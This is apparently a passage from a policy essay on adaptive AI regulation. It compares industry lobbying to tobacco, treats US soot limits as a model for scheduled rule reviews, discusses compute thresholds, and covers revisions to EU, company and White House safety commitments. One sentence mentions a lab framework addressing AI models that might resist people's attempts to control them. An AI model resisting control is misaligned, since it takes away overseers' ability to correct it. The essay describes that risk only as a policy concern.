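Some of the AI industry's tactics resemble the tobacco industry's. Both industries funded academic research, promoted voluntary commitments and sought pre-emption. Cigarette companies lobbied for weak state laws that would override stricter city smoking bans, because they found it much harder to win in hundreds of city councils. The largest difference is that cigarette makers jointly denied the danger of smoking, whereas several AI companies publicise the danger of AI and finance opposing campaigns. Legislators can therefore use one company's knowledge to test another's claims, though they will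 lose that advantage if the companies agree on a common position or merge.

### Ways to preserve leverage

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, independent funding for research, and stronger transparency and ethics rules. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes measures that Birhane and colleagues borrow from campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries, including binding rules for contact between officials and companies. AI regulators need information that only the companies have, so they can't avoid them as strictly as a health ministry can avoid cigarette makers, but they can publish a record of every meeting.

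Other measures would reduce the cost of saying no to a company:

- Agencies could require contracts that let them switch AI suppliers within a fixed time, and practise doing it.
- States that offer tax breaks for data centres could spread them over many years and stop paying if the owner breaks safety rules. This uses the obsolescing bargain in the public's favour.
- Legislatures could fund regulators through fees on frontier developers, set by law so that neither the companies nor a hostile administration can easily cut them.
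- Officials who write or enforce AI rules could face a waiting period before joining a company they regulated. The period should come with better pay, or fewer experts will take the job.
- Congress could set a federal floor and leave states free to exceed it. Companies would face some duplicated work, but a captured federal regulator would not be the only one able to act.

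## The record of rules designed to be revised

Even a regulator that no company has captured can enforce only existing law, and laws about AI can go out of date within a few years. An adaptive rule includes a planned process for revising it as evidence arrives. The idea is older than modern AI, and *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation*, a 2016 conference report from the International Risk Governance Council, discusses examples from medicine, cars, air pollution and flood defences.

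| Method | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Officials must reconsider the rule by a set date | American air-quality limits, every five years |
| Expiry date | The rule lapses unless the legislature renews it | American tax breaks for wind and solar power |
| Adjustable threshold | An agency can change a number without a new law | The amount of computing that triggers the EU's strictest rules for AI models |
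| Supervised trial | Regulators permit limited use, collect data, then widen or withdraw permission | Early approval of a new drug for the patients likely to benefit most |
| Commitment triggered by a test | A test result sets off a safeguard chosen beforehand | Stronger security for a model that could help make biological weapons |

A rule with a scheduled review stays in force if officials miss the review, but a rule with an expiry date lapses if the legislature doesn't renew it in time. Expiry dates therefore suit restrictions that people expect to become unnecessary. They are risky for safety rules, because opponents can end a rule just by blocking the vote to renew it.

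### How American soot limits kept up with the science

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American programmes that routinely revise their rules. To count, a programme needed both a prior commitment to reconsider the rule and a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the review. Only five of the 32 initiatives they examined qualified. Some agencies changed rules without learning much first, while others studied their rules but never changed them. Six of the initiatives were promises of regular reviews, but McCray and colleagues couldn't confirm that any reviews had happened.

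The best example is the limit on fine particles in the air, or soot. In 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its main air-quality standards every five years. EPA researchers summarise the evidence on a pollutant, and an independent committee of scientists checks their summary. Other officials then decide whether to change the limit.

These reviews changed what the EPA measured as well as how much pollution it allowed. At first it measured all airborne particles together. When studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, it switched to those under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that controlling particles provides about 90% of the benefits of Clean Air Act rules, and that those rules provide about three quarters of the benefits of all federal regulation. Particle controls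 would then provide roughly two thirds of the benefits of all federal regulation, although the estimates are very uncertain.

It helped that Congress required the reviews and that people could sue when the EPA missed a deadline, which it often did. Congress also paid for extra research, which scientists aimed at the questions the next reviews would have to answer. Because the scientists who assessed the evidence didn't set the limit, it was harder for political pressure to distort their findings.

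The system recently withstood an attempt by the EPA itself to undo a revision. In 2024 the agency cut the annual soot limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. Its scientific committee had unanimously found the old limit inadequate (Jones, 2026, *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*). Under President Trump, the EPA asked a court to strike down the new limit, but the judges unanimously refused in June (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*). A second court then gave the EPA until February 6, 2027 to identify the areas that violate the limit, according to *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group.

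The soot reviews are much too slow for AI, however. The previous limit, set in 2012, stood for twelve years. Legislators could copy the enforceable deadlines, research money and independent scientists, but would need a far shorter cycle.

### What a three-year delay means

If the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter keeps doubling every nine months, a legislature that takes three years to pass a law will see four doublings:

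$$2^{36/9} = 2^4 = 16$$

Suppose legislators drafting a bill set its threshold at the size of a training run that would occupy 1% of the chips sold that quarter. Three years later, the same run would occupy about 0.06% of a quarter's chips. A threshold meant for a handful of companies might then cover dozens.

A sixteenfold increase in chips doesn't mean that AI will be sixteen times more capable or the law sixteen times less useful. Companies use many of those chips to serve customers, not to train models. A duty to report incidents or protect whistleblowers doesn't depend on the number of chips, so it could be just as relevant after four doublings. Fixed numbers in a law become outdated much faster. If an agency could update a number within nine months, the number of chips would only double before the update, instead of growing sixteenfold.

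The EU's AI Act was proposed in April 2021 and entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through that period, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal lacked. But ChatGPT did not weaken the case for the proposal's ban on governments scoring citizens' social behaviour.

### Compute thresholds

Legislators like compute thresholds because companies can estimate a model's training compute before they build it. But as chips get cheaper, more models cross a fixed threshold, while better algorithms let equally capable models stay under it. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using 3.7 × 10^24. At the sixfold yearly gains that Genewein and colleagues also cite, the developer would need about 4.6 × 10^23.

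This is already a problem for the state frontier laws, which set a threshold of 10^26 operations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. California's law still covers a company that has trained one larger model, but it might not require a release report for a smaller model that is more dangerous.

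The 10^26 figure comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required the Commerce Department to update the definition regularly, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the department had finished its reporting rule. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and the European Commission can change that number without new legislation. Under California's SB 53, a state department must recommend updates to the law's main definitions by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them.

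### Whether revisions have tightened or loosened AI rules

| Rule | Revision | Direction | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting threshold | Trump revoked the order, January 2025 | Loosened | Opposition to Biden's AI policy |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | Experts completed a code of practice, July 2025 | Mostly tightened | General duties needed practical detail |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | The EU postponed the main duties | Loosened | Technical standards weren't ready |
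| New York's RAISE Act | The governor negotiated lower fines, December 2025 | Loosened | A compromise before signing |
| State frontier laws | Illinois added yearly audits, July 2026 | Tightened | A wish for outside checks |
| OpenAI's safety framework | New version, April 2025 | Mostly loosened | A narrower focus and concern about rivals |
| Google DeepMind's safety framework | New version, September 2025 | Tightened | New kinds of risk |
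| Anthropic's safety framework | New version, February 2026 | Looser on pausing, tighter on disclosure | Rivals hadn't promised to pause |

#### The European Union

Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice, with comments from about a thousand participants. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a simple way to show that it complies with the AI Act. The code tells developers of the most capable models to assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Successive drafts loosened some requirements, for instance by moving large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that companies had to assess to a list they might consider. Meta refused to sign the final code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

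The Act's main duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply in August 2026. The EU postponed them to December 2027, and the equivalent duties for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The Commission argued that companies couldn't comply properly before technical standards existed, but it was also under pressure from businesses and the American government to weaken its digital rules. The missing standards were a real problem, but the delay leaves job applicants without the Act's protection from faulty hiring software for another 16 months.

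#### Company frameworks

Companies' safety frameworks commit them to adding safeguards if tests find dangerous capabilities, and these commitments can work. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical knowledge make biological or chemical weapons. But about a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against some sophisticated insiders.

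In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that pausing while less careful competitors continued might not make the world safer. The revised policy added regular public risk reports and some outside review. A looser promise gives outsiders less to hold a company to, but it doesn't necessarily make the company less careful, since Anthropic later chose to delay a training run.

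OpenAI's 2025 framework dropped persuasion from the severe risks it tracks and allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework and expanded its treatment of models that might resist people's attempts to control them.

Companies have mostly tightened their frameworks in response to new dangers and loosened them in response to competition. A law that bound all the companies would remove much of the competitive pressure to loosen their frameworks.

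### The White House Accord

Voluntary promises sometimes become legal duties. In May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. In September 2025, California required the largest developers to publish them. But voluntary promises can also delay laws, as when the British tobacco industry used voluntary agreements to avoid binding rules.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence may or may not be revised. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". The pact refers only vaguely to future laws, and Amodei told reporters it was just "a start".

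The Accord had no deadlines until the White House published the dates below on December 3. The dates come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), which lists SpaceX, xAI's parent, instead of xAI among the companies.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
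| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Dates make a broken promise easier to spot, but the commitments are still voluntary. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire an auditor on December 31 and keep its promise without completing an audit. The FTC could pursue a company for deception if it lied about hiring an auditor, but a company that openly missed the deadline for hiring one would probably suffer only embarrassment.

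The administration has sent mixed signals about whether it wants to go further. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the framework legal force.

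Congress could do that itself but has made little progress. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would also have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws. On the morning of the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiations over a Senate bill had stalled, so the signing didn't cause the deadlock, though it may have made legislation seem less urgent. A Republican objection then blocked a separate safety bill from Democratic senator Mark Warner, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

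### Britain's plans for the G20

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that people must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will lead the G20 group of major economies in 2027 and hopes to turn such broad principles into an agreement among its members, the "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

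Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight. Burnham's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to place binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models.

Common standards are worth seeking because they would make it harder for companies to play countries off against one another. But G20 leaders decide by consensus and their declarations aren't legally binding, so Britain would still need a law to make the compact binding at home. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China. Britain could require incident reports without either country's support, and other countries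 could copy the law, much as New York and Illinois copied parts of California's.

### Objections to adaptive rules

Companies dislike rules that might change after they have invested. According to IRGC, they also worry that regulators will only make the rules stricter. A legislature could reassure them by limiting how often and how far a threshold can change, and by requiring advance notice. But permanent rules can become outdated. Regulators once required extra metal in cast parts because casting was poorly understood, and the requirement remained after that was no longer true.

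Reviews also give lobbyists a date to prepare for. In 2012 the American government set fuel-economy targets for cars up to 2025 and promised to review the later ones. The Obama administration kept the targets in January 2017, but the Trump administration reopened the review after carmakers asked. In 2020 it cut the required annual improvement from about 5% to 1.5%. A new president might have weakened the targets even without a planned review. In the soot case, however, the government faced a published scientific record and a law requiring it to protect health, and it lost.

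An agency may also lack the legal power to revise a rule. Biden's threshold disappeared with his executive order, and in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. But legislatures can give agencies this power explicitly. In 2001 the same court unanimously upheld Congress's decision to let the EPA set air-quality limits, because the law required the agency to protect public health. An AI law could similarly state what a compute threshold is meant to achieve and let an agency adjust the number.

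### Planning for slower, steady or faster progress

Public bodies that use AI also need rules that will work whether progress slows, stays steady or speeds up. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes a framework for ministries, courts, regulators and other large agencies. It draws on OECD scenarios in which AI progress by 2030 could stall, slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate. The OECD thinks current evidence can't rule out any of them.

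The framework has six layers. An agency monitors what AI can do, then sorts its uses of AI by type of risk and by how easily people could reverse an error. It sets "if-then" triggers for stricter controls and combines several safeguards so that no single failure is disastrous. It redesigns jobs and responsibilities around the AI. Finally, it reviews everything on a fixed cycle, such as every three or six months.

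For example, an agency might let AI recommend decisions on disability benefits. The agency could decide in advance that if random checks found more than 2% of refusals to be wrong, people would handle all refusals until an independent review was complete. That trigger would work however fast AI progressed, because it depends on the error rate and not on a forecast of progress.

The review cycle depends more on the speed of AI progress. At Mozilla's estimated doubling time of 5.5 months, the length of task that closed models can complete would slightly more than double between half-yearly reviews. If the doubling time fell to three months, that length would quadruple between reviews, so the agency should also hold a review whenever its supplier replaced the model. If progress stalled, frequent reviews would mostly take up staff time, and the agency could safely hold fewer.

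The framework is a sensible checklist, but Xavier acknowledges that nobody has tested it. It doesn't specify how high error rates or capabilities should be before controls tighten, which officials will find hardest to decide. It also relies heavily on agencies to revise their own rules, but McCray and colleagues found that no agency had enthusiastically promoted doing so. Legislatures could make the reviews compulsory, fund them, and have an outside body check the evidence. Without such requirements, a busy agency might skip its reviews, as the EPA probably would have if nobody had been able to sue.
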